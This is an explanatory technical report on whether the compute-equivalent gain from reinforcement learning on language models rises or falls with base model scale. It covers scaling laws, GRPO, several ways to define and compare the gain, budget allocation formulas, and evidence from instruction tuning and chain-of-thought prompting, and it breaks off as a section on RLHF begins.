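# Does the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning grow or shrink with base model scale?

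## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model, and how the gain is priced in compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in two broad stages. Pretraining trains the network to predict an enormous collection of text and code, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into a model that follows instructions, writes programs and solves problems. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts.

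On many tests, a model trained with RL scores as well as a base model pretrained with several times as much compute. That multiple is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of RL. It could stay the same, grow or shrink as base models get larger or are pretrained for longer. Which of these happens affects how developers should spend their money and how fast forecasters should expect AI to improve.

### Pretraining and its scaling laws

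A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average error on text held back from training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

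Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with a formula in the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $T$:

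$$L(N, T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. Both are power laws, so each time $N$ or $T$ doubles, its term shrinks by a fixed fraction.

A fixed compute budget has a best split between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, which works out to [about 20 tokens per parameter]. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this rule of thumb.

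Chinchilla was trained to test the rule. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher across a wide range of tests. Training that balances parameters and tokens in this way is called "compute-optimal" or "Chinchilla-optimal".

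Under the power laws, pretraining brings steady progress, but each further improvement takes much more compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the 20-to-1 ratio corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35 for both terms. At that value, a hundredfold increase in compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and cuts the reducible part of the loss (everything above $E$) to about 45% of its previous value.

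### From base model to RL, on one maths problem

A base model asked how many positive divisors 360 has might give the correct answer, 24, or it might write a second exercise, because textbooks often follow one question with another. Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next, training the model on worked examples that pair a question with a clean solution. The model still predicts text, but its output now resembles the answers developers want.

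RL needs no worked solution. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem, say eight, and a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, 24. If two attempts are right, they get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. This is called RL with verifiable rewards because a program can verify the answer.

A popular algorithm for the next step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, an "advantage" relative to the rest of its group:

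$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats over many problems.

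GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so practitioners often sample many attempts per problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. This suggests that the value of RL could depend on the base model, because the model's starting ability determines which problems provide a signal.

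*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO and took a 7-billion-parameter model through all the stages in order. The base model scored 36.2% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the score to 46.8%, and RL on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each, raised it to 51.7%. The rewards came from a second network trained to judge solutions. Later recipes, such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), use a verifier that gives 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise.

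RL itself uses compute, both to generate attempts and to update the model. For DeepSeekMath, the amount looks modest. With attempts capped at 1,024 tokens, one pass through the questions would generate at most about 9.4 billion tokens, compared with 500 billion in the last stretch of the base model's pretraining.

Scores like these are usually pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model gets a problem right a quarter of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 25% and its pass@8 is about 90%. Training that raised its success rate to 100% would add 75 points to pass@1 but only about 10 to pass@8, so the apparent size of an RL gain depends heavily on the measure.

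### Compute as a common currency

RL raised DeepSeekMath's score by 4.9 points on MATH and by 5.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems on which the model already scored 82.9%. Points alone don't show which improvement was greater. Pretraining loss can't be used to compare them either, because it describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

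Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed pricing such gains in pretraining compute. Their definition applies to any "post-training enhancement", meaning any technique that improves a model after its initial training. It has four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a compute-optimal model with training compute $C$ and no enhancement.
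2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of an optimally trained model with the same compute $C$ plus the enhancement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$, again with optimal training.
4. The CEG is $C'/C$.

Suppose a base model pretrained with $10^{24}$ FLOPs scores 40% on a maths test, and RL raises its score to 60%. Suppose also that base models in the same family gain 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A base model would then need $10^{25}$ FLOPs to score 60% without RL, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10.

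If only the second supposition changes, so that the family gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching 60% without RL would take $10^{26}$ FLOPs. The same RL run, with the same 20-point improvement, would then have a CEG of 100. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG can mean that the enhancement is powerful, or just that extra pretraining does little for the benchmark. The CEG has no meaningful value if no base model of any size can do the task.

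A CEG applies to one benchmark and one model family. The extra compute in step 3 is used to train on more of the general pretraining data, not on text chosen to suit the benchmark. $C$ excludes the compute used by the enhancement itself, which Davidson and colleagues recorded separately. Most of the methods they surveyed had a CEG above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Leaving out so little compute changes little, but it would matter for an RL run that used as much compute as pretraining.

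The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has a forerunner in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023). Hilton and colleagues wanted scaling laws for agents that learn to play games, but found raw scores too irregular. In the shooting game StarPilot, for instance, reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some ability at aiming and dodging, while going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in the family to the same score. The CEG is the ratio of two such quantities, one for the model with the enhancement and one for the model without it, but it counts pretraining compute, whereas Hilton and colleagues counted the compute used for RL.

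### Whether the multiple holds at other scales

Each CEG is measured at one value of $C$ and may differ at another. Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG at the scale of the experiment that introduced the method, avoided extrapolating to larger models, and did not try to quantify how the gains change with scale. They noticed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, usually helps bigger models more. But they listed the general relationship between the CEG and training compute as an open question, and called for controlled experiments within a single model family.

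They also noticed that the CEG can be defined in two ways, which agree if it is constant but can differ if it varies with compute. The first definition is how many times more compute a model without RL would need to match a model with it. The second is how many times less compute a model with RL would need to match a model without it. Suppose that, by the first definition, the gain is 10x at $10^{24}$ FLOPs but only 5x at $2 \times 10^{23}$. By the second definition, the gain at $10^{24}$ is 5x, because the $2 \times 10^{23}$ model with RL matches the $10^{24}$ model without it.

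Suppose RL improves today's base model as much as 10x more pretraining compute would, which is roughly what one estimate gives for reasoning models. A developer then pretrains a new base model with 100 times more compute, say $10^{26}$ FLOPs instead of $10^{24}$. The gain from RL might shrink to 3x, stay at 10x or grow to 30x. After RL, the new model would then perform like a base model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$, $10^{27}$ or $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOPs, respectively.

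"100 times more compute" is ambiguous. The developer could follow the Chinchilla rule and increase parameters and tokens tenfold each, or keep the network the same size and train it on 100 times more tokens. The gain from RL may differ between these two cases, so evidence about larger models does not automatically apply to models with longer pretraining.

Whether the multiple grows or shrinks with base scale affects how developers should divide their budget between training the base model and RL. If it grows, a bigger base model improves results both through its own ability and by increasing what RL adds. If it shrinks, some of the money might be better spent on a longer RL run on a smaller model. Long RL runs are already a design goal at Microsoft AI (2026), which optimised the RL framework behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model for gains that continue over many thousands of steps, with performance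 rising in proportion to the logarithm of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log perplexity of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecaster who applies an RL multiple from older base models to the new ones is assuming that the multiple is constant.

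The same assumption affects a proposal for slowing AI down. Pachocki suggested that developers use pretraining loss as a shared safety measure, and one version of the idea is to cap it. How much a cap would achieve depends on how far models can still improve on top of a capped base. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) covers 19 reasoning models with public parameters. At a fixed base-model loss, their scores on a combined capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the pace of the best open models. But that estimate includes every improvement outside pretraining loss, not just RL. It also comes from a linear formula with separate terms for loss and release date, which gives post-training the same yearly gain at every level of base-model loss. The formula therefore cannot show whether the gain is larger on a stronger base.

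## Multiplicative and additive readings of the gain

Ivanov's formula has a built-in assumption about how post-training and base scale interact. To avoid that assumption, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has to be a function of compute, with its own value at each scale, rather than a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines such a function for changes in pretraining methods, and the definition also applies to RL.

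### The gain as a function of compute

For an old training method $A$ and an improved method $A'$, Gundlach and colleagues define $f$ so that a model trained with $A'$ on $C/f(C)$ FLOPs performs as well as a model trained with $A$ on $C$ FLOPs. If $f(10^{22}) = 10$, the improved method needs $10^{21}$ FLOPs to match the old one at $10^{22}$. For RL, $A$ is pretraining alone, $A'$ is pretraining followed by a given RL run, and $C$ counts only pretraining compute.

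The $C$ in this definition is the baseline's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the enhanced model's. Write $G(C)$ for their version, in which a model pretrained with $C$ FLOPs and then given RL matches a plain base model pretrained with $C \cdot G(C)$ FLOPs. Both functions describe the same pairs of models, so

$$f\big(C \cdot G(C)\big) = G(C)$$

As long as more pretraining always improves the model with RL, the two give the same answer on whether the gain rises, falls or stays constant, even where they give different sizes for it. The calculations below use $G$ unless they say otherwise.

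Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls a method scale-independent if its CEG is the same at every level of compute, and scale-dependent if it varies. If a developer knows that a method is scale-independent, one test at any scale is enough to measure its CEG, but a scale-dependent method needs tests at many scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability against the logarithm of training compute and shows better software as a shift of the curve to the left. A constant CEG moves every point by the same distance, while a varying CEG also changes the shape of the curve.

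Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls an advance "compute-independent" if it already helps at small scale, even if the benefit accelerates as models grow. An advance that is compute-independent in this sense could still have a CEG that rises with scale.

### A measured case of a growing multiple

The clearest example comes from pretraining. Before 2017, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. The Transformer, which underlies today's models, can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds on the same web text. The models ranged from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the best loss at each level of compute and fitted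 a power law to the result.

The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77x.

The exponents also determine how fast the multiple grows. If the baseline's reducible loss falls as $C^{-a}$ and the improved method's as $C^{-b}$, then the multiple $f(C)$ is proportional to $C^{\,1-a/b}$. With $a = 0.067$ for the LSTM and $b = 0.093$ for the Transformer, the exponent $1-a/b$ is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the multiple.

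Gains extrapolated this way are sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the changes they studied gave a combined 3,360x gain over LSTMs at 2023 compute. When they varied the gap by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, the estimate ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

Most of the other changes they tested seemed to give a constant multiple, usually less than 2x. They built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing four later refinements (activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), and its loss fell with an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Switching optimisers also left the exponent nearly unchanged. However, the multiples looked constant only over the range of the experiments. By the formula above, even the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would increase the multiple by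 about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, and double it over seven orders of magnitude.

A multiple can also look constant because it hasn't been tested at different scales. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Gundlach and colleagues took a constant 2x gain from earlier literature. Forethought cites two papers, one that puts the gain at 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and another that puts it at 20x at $10^{20}$. The sizes differ, but in both papers the gain keeps growing with compute. Forethought also cites a case in which filtering the training data helps at small compute but eventually does harm as compute grows, so its CEG falls below 1.

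A multiple can also fall and then rise with scale. The Chinchilla rule replaced an earlier one, published in 2020, that put much more of any extra compute into parameters and less into data. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It gives about 1.5x at $10^{17}$ FLOPs, almost exactly 1x at $10^{19}$, where the two rules nearly coincide, and 3.7x at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. Measurements at only the two lower scales would have suggested that the gain was disappearing.

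It is hard to tell from historical data alone whether the gain is a constant multiple or one that grows with scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models with a formula in which better algorithms multiply "effective compute" by a factor that depends on the year but not on scale. It also tested variants with different or changing exponents. The chosen formula explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results, and the variants typically explained between 88% and 91%.

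The choice matters because a multiple that grows with scale can be mistaken for repeated new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which Transformers are $N$ times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and $10N$ times as efficient at 2025 scale. A field that adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones would appear, under a constant-multiple formula, to have made another tenfold algorithmic improvement. The same mistake is possible with RL, because a rise in its measured CEG from one generation of models to the next could come from better RL methods, more RL compute or a larger base model.

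The gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues' projected series of mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but, under their flat 2x assumption, gains nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues did not study RL, but noted that it might depend on scale. According to Forethought, no published work expresses RL's compute-equivalent gain as a clean function of FLOPs, as existing work does for pretraining loss. Forethought expects the gain to vary at least somewhat with scale, partly because RL needs some successes to reinforce, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

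### Four readings of one measurement

A made-up example shows how much a single measurement leaves open. Let the base model's error on some set of tasks fall with pretraining compute as

$$L(C) = C^{-0.1}$$

where $L$ is reducible loss on those tasks (not pretraining loss) and $C = 1$ is the compute of a small base model. That model has a loss of 1. An RL run cuts it by 20%, to 0.8. A plain base model would reach 0.8 when $C^{-0.1} = 0.8$, which gives $C = 0.8^{-10} \approx 9.3$. The CEG is 9.3.

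A base model pretrained with 1,000 times the compute has a loss of $1000^{-0.1} \approx 0.501$ before RL. At least four different predictions of how the same RL run would affect this model fit the first measurement exactly.

Under the multiplicative reading, RL always cuts loss by 20%. The loss after RL is $0.8\,C^{-0.1}$, or 0.401 at $C = 1{,}000$, and the CEG is $0.8^{-10} \approx 9.3$ at every scale.

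RL may also steepen the curve, as the Transformer did, so that the loss after RL is $0.8\,C^{-0.11}$. The CEG is then $9.3 \times C^{0.1}$. At $C = 1{,}000$, the loss is 0.374 and the CEG is about 19, double its value at $C = 1$.

If RL is additive in score, it subtracts 0.2 from the loss at any scale. That takes the larger model from 0.501 to 0.301, and a base model without RL would need about 163 times the compute to match it. Reducing loss by 0.2 through pretraining alone takes a much larger increase in compute for the larger model than for a smaller one.

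If RL is additive in compute, it is equivalent to 8.3 extra units of pretraining compute at every scale, so the CEG is $1 + 8.3/C$. At $C = 1{,}000$, the extra 8.3 units barely change the loss, and the CEG is about 1.01.

| CEG of the same RL run | $C = 1$ | $C = 10$ | $C = 100$ | $C = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative: cuts loss by 20% | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Steeper exponent: 0.11 instead of 0.10 | 9.3 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
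| Additive in score: subtracts 0.2 | 9.3 | 18 | 45 | 163 |
| Additive in compute: worth 8.3 units | 9.3 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

All four agree at $C = 1$, so no measurement there can distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model. Such an estimate gives one point on a curve.

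A second measurement helps distinguish the multiplicative reading from a steeper exponent only if it is taken at a compute level far enough from the first. At $C = 10$, the predicted loss is 0.635 under the multiplicative reading and 0.621 under the steeper exponent. Noise could easily hide this difference of about 2%. At $C = 1{,}000$, the difference is still only 7%, even though one CEG is twice the other.

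The choice of index also has large effects here. Under the steeper exponent, the CEG at 1,000 units is 19 if those units belong to the model with RL, as in Davidson and colleagues' definition, but 14 if they belong to the baseline. Under the additive-in-score reading, the two figures are 163 and 29. In each case, both figures come from the same curves.

The additive-in-score reading can describe a power-law loss only over a limited range. The base model's loss reaches 0.2 at about 10 million units, where subtracting the constant would leave no reducible loss and make the CEG infinite.

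Researchers have compared two of these forms directly for supervised fine-tuning, though not for RL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. With $X$ as model size or pretraining data and $D_f$ as fine-tuning data, they fitted a multiplicative law and an additive one:

$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D_f^{\beta}} + E \qquad\text{and}\qquad L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

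Under the multiplicative law, a given increase in fine-tuning data has the same effect as multiplying $X$ by a fixed factor at every scale. Under the additive law, it reduces loss by the same amount at every scale, so the equivalent factor grows with $X$. On held-out English–German translation results, the average error across fine-tuning methods was 0.0048 for the multiplicative law and 0.0079 for the additive law when $X$ was model size. When $X$ was pretraining data, the errors were 0.0068 and 0.0069. These results mildly support a constant factor as models get larger, but provide no evidence either way as pretraining gets longer.

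Even the standard law for pretraining may have the wrong form. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, with no interaction between them. *Skaling* (2026) reports that omitting the interaction causes systematic errors at the edges of the tested range, and that one extra exponent linking the two terms makes extrapolations 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. An additive law can therefore fit the middle of that range well and still make poor predictions for larger models.

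### Turning points into compute

Most RL results come as benchmark scores, not as losses that follow a tidy power law. Let $S(C)$ be the base model's score and let $b$ be the number of points it gains per tenfold increase in pretraining compute near the scale of interest. Then a base model with compute $C'$ scores roughly

$$S(C') \approx S(C) + b \,\log_{10}\frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose RL adds $\Delta S$ points. The matching base model is the one for which $S(C') = S(C) + \Delta S$, and since $C'/C$ is the CEG,

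$$\log_{10} \text{CEG} \approx \frac{\Delta S}{b}$$

The CEG therefore depends on the ratio of the points RL adds to the points pretraining adds per tenfold increase in compute, and both can change with scale. Suppose RL adds 10 points to a small model at a scale where pretraining also adds 10 points per tenfold increase. The CEG is 10. On a larger model, RL adds 15 points, but the benchmark has reached its steep middle range and pretraining now adds 25 points per tenfold increase. The CEG falls to $10^{0.6}$, or about 4, even though RL adds more points than it did on the small model.

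The opposite happens near the top of a benchmark. If RL adds only 5 points but pretraining adds 4 per tenfold increase in compute, the CEG is about 18. Davidson and colleagues warn about flat baselines, where $b$ is small. They met an extreme case when estimating the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on the Aqua dataset. Without it, a 175-billion-parameter model scored below a 52-billion-parameter one, so $b$ was negative. The calculation gave a CEG of 0.05, which they called meaningless.

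The rule also implies that a gain being additive in score does not by itself determine whether the CEG grows or shrinks with scale. If the baseline score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, $b$ is constant, and adding a fixed number of points at every scale is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. In the worked example, the multiple grew because the loss curve flattened.

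Because $b$ appears in the exponent, the CEG estimate is sensitive to uncertainty about it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that ten times the effective compute improves an AI by about one standard deviation of human performance within a profession. At that rate, an enhancement worth half a standard deviation would have a CEG of about 3. But the post also mentions estimates of two or more standard deviations per tenfold increase. At two, the same enhancement would have a CEG of 1.8.

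The rule is an approximation for small gains or straight baselines. In the worked example, the slope of the loss curve at $C = 1$ gives a CEG of 7.4 instead of 9.3, and for the constant subtraction at $C = 1{,}000$ it gives 54 instead of 163. Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound by finding a smaller enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one. Where no such pair existed but plain models had been tested at three or more scales, their method allowed fitting a curve to the baseline scores and reading off the compute at which it reaches the enhanced score. A fitted power law can follow a curved baseline, but they advise caution with such estimates because benchmark scores often plateau or even fall as models grow.

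### What each reading implies for spending

So far we have held the size of the RL run fixed. But a developer with a budget $B = C_{\text{pre}} + C_{\text{RL}}$ has to choose how much of it to use for RL.

Under the multiplicative reading, let effective compute be

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C_{\text{pre}} \times C_{\text{RL}}^{\,g}$$

where $g$ measures how quickly the multiple grows with RL compute, and the unit of RL compute is the size of run at which the multiple is 1. Taking logarithms and substituting $C_{\text{pre}} = B - C_{\text{RL}}$ gives $\ln(B - C_{\text{RL}}) + g \ln C_{\text{RL}}$. This is largest when

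$$\frac{1}{B - C_{\text{RL}}} = \frac{g}{C_{\text{RL}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{B} = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

The best share of the budget to spend on RL does not depend on the budget's size. If $g = 0.25$, for example, it is 20%.

This can confuse comparisons between models. A developer who keeps the share at 20% while the budget grows a thousandfold runs RL a thousand times longer, which multiplies the gain by $1000^{0.25} \approx 5.6$. A CEG of 5 would become 28, even though a given RL run yields the same multiple on the large base as on the small one. An experiment that measures how the CEG depends on base scale has to hold RL compute fixed or account for its growth.

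Suppose instead that RL contributes an amount of effective compute that simply adds to pretraining, with diminishing returns:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C_{\text{pre}} + k\,C_{\text{RL}}^{\,h}, \qquad 0 < h < 1$$

One more FLOP of pretraining always adds 1. One more FLOP of RL adds $k h\, C_{\text{RL}}^{\,h-1}$, which falls as the run gets longer. The developer should extend the run until the two are equal, at

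$$C_{\text{RL}} = (kh)^{1/(1-h)}$$

The best amount of RL compute does not depend on the total budget. With $k = 20$ and $h = 0.5$, the best RL run uses 100 units, which is 10% of a budget of 1,000 but only 0.1% of a budget of 100,000. Under this law, every further FLOP should go to pretraining once the RL run has reached its best size, so a shrinking CEG is not a reason to run longer RL on a smaller base. The law breaks down for budgets below 100, where it implies doing RL with no pretraining at all, which cannot work for a language model that never produces a successful attempt.

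If pretraining and RL contribute separate terms to the loss, the answer changes again. With $L = C_{\text{pre}}^{-\alpha} + K\,C_{\text{RL}}^{-\beta}$, the optimal RL compute is proportional to $C_{\text{pre}}^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. As the total budget grows, RL's share of compute stays constant if $\alpha = \beta$, rises if RL's term falls more slowly with compute than pretraining's ($\beta < \alpha$), and shrinks if RL's term falls faster ($\beta > \alpha$).

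RL might also have a steeper return on a better base, so that $g$ increases with pretraining compute. If $g$ is 0.1 at one unit of pretraining and rises by 0.023 with each tenfold increase, the best RL share goes from about 14% at a budget of 1,000 to about 17% at a budget of 1 million. The share rises slowly because pretraining now has the added benefit of making RL more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law with this kind of interaction to chess models, and the best RL share under that law rises from about 20% to 28% as total compute grows.

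So a rule for allocating compute may reflect the chosen equation as much as the data. The same problem arises in choosing a mixture of pretraining text sources. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), an additive law implies that the best mixture is the same at every model size and amount of data, because the mixture has its own term, separate from those two variables. A joint law lets the best mixture change with scale, and it often reduced the estimation error significantly.

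### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one raises the benefit of adding more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that benefit. Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements, because some algorithms do little at small scale but become useful with large amounts of compute. Whether pretraining and RL are complements depends on how one measures the benefit.

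In the worked example, under the multiplicative reading, the RL run reduces loss by 0.20 on the small model and 0.10 on the large one, so the two inputs are substitutes when the gain is measured in points of loss. The run cuts each model's loss by 20%, so the inputs are neither substitutes nor complements on a logarithmic scale, which compares proportions. The run is equivalent to 8.3 units of pretraining compute on the small model and about 8,300 on the large one, so the inputs are complements when the gain is measured in compute.

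| Benefit of the RL run, from $C = 1$ to $C = 1{,}000$ | Score: loss removed | Log score: share of loss removed | Compute: units of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.20 to 0.10: substitutes | 20% to 20%: neither | 8.3 to 8,300: complements |
| Steeper exponent | 0.20 to 0.13: substitutes | 20% to 25%: complements | 8.3 to 17,600: complements |
| Additive in score | 0.20 to 0.20: neither | 20% to 40%: complements | 8.3 to 162,000: complements |
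| Additive in compute | 0.20 to 0.0004: substitutes | 20% to 0.08%: substitutes | 8.3 to 8.3: neither |

When loss follows a power law in compute, equal proportional cuts in loss correspond to equal multiples of compute. The CEG therefore rises with base model scale where the log-score column shows complements and falls where it shows substitutes. When a benchmark score is linear in the logarithm of compute, equal gains in points correspond to equal multiples of compute, so the raw score gives the direction of the CEG.

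However, complementarity on this scale does not determine how much of the compute budget should go to RL. In the law that adds separate losses for pretraining and RL, a given increase in RL compute produces a larger CEG on larger bases. But if the two exponents are equal, the best share for RL is the same at every budget. Although a rising CEG would make RL more valuable on a large base, the developer would also need to know how quickly the returns to a longer RL run diminish before giving RL a larger share.

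## How gains from earlier post-training methods changed with model size

Between 2021 and 2024, before RL with verifiable rewards became standard, researchers applied several other post-training methods to models of different sizes. Most did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), but their results often show whether it rose or fell with model size. For example, if a method made a small model worse and a large one better, its CEG was below 1 for the small model and above 1 for the large one.

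### Instruction tuning, 2021

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to a 137-billion-parameter Google base model, using more than 60 existing datasets. They grouped the datasets by task type and tested each model only on types left out of its fine-tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no solved examples in the prompt for either model.

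Wei and colleagues then compared five model sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, fine-tuning each for 30,000 steps (about 246 million tokens). Instruction tuning substantially improved the 68-billion and 137-billion models on unfamiliar tasks, but made the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

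Later small models fared better. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) selected instructions by how much information they carry, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving as the number of selected instructions grew from 10,000 to 50,000. This suggests that the harm to small models in the FLAN result depended partly on the data. It doesn't refute that result, because it compares larger and smaller amounts of tuning rather than tuned and untuned models, and uses a benchmark of open-ended requests.

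### Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting involves no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems in the prompt, usually eight, with the reasoning written out. The baseline prompt gave only the answers. The table shows accuracy (%) without and with the reasoning for three sizes of Google's PaLM, on two sets of maths word problems and a test of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible.

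| PaLM size | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 → 4.1 | 26.2 → 30.5 | 55.1 → 75.2 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 → 29.9 | 61.8 → 80.3 | 72.1 → 93.6 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 → 56.9 | 79.2 → 93.3 | 80.5 → 95.4 |

On GSM8K, the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting grew with model size. Among OpenAI's models, it lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.4% but raised the 175-billion-parameter model's from 15.6% to 46.9%. The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the method starts to help at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters.

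Other tasks did not fit this threshold. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's score on the sports test by 20 points. On a task that asks for the last letters of two words, the same model scored about 18% with the prompt, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without it. All the PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size. The prompt's CEG on this task was therefore above 67 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

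Wei and colleagues thought the method helps most when the task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and the scaling curve is relatively flat. A flat curve also inflates the compute-equivalent gain.

Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using Anthropic models, which were probably less undertrained than PaLM. For a 52-billion-parameter model, chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of only 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets, and the benefit was not noticeably larger at 175 billion parameters. These tasks were less mathematical, which probably explains part of the difference from the PaLM estimate.

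The 100-billion-parameter threshold no longer holds either. By 2024, DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% on GSM8K before RL, compared with 56.9% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. RL has also largely replaced chain-of-thought prompting, because reasoning models learn in training to write out their steps.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2022

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. RL then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

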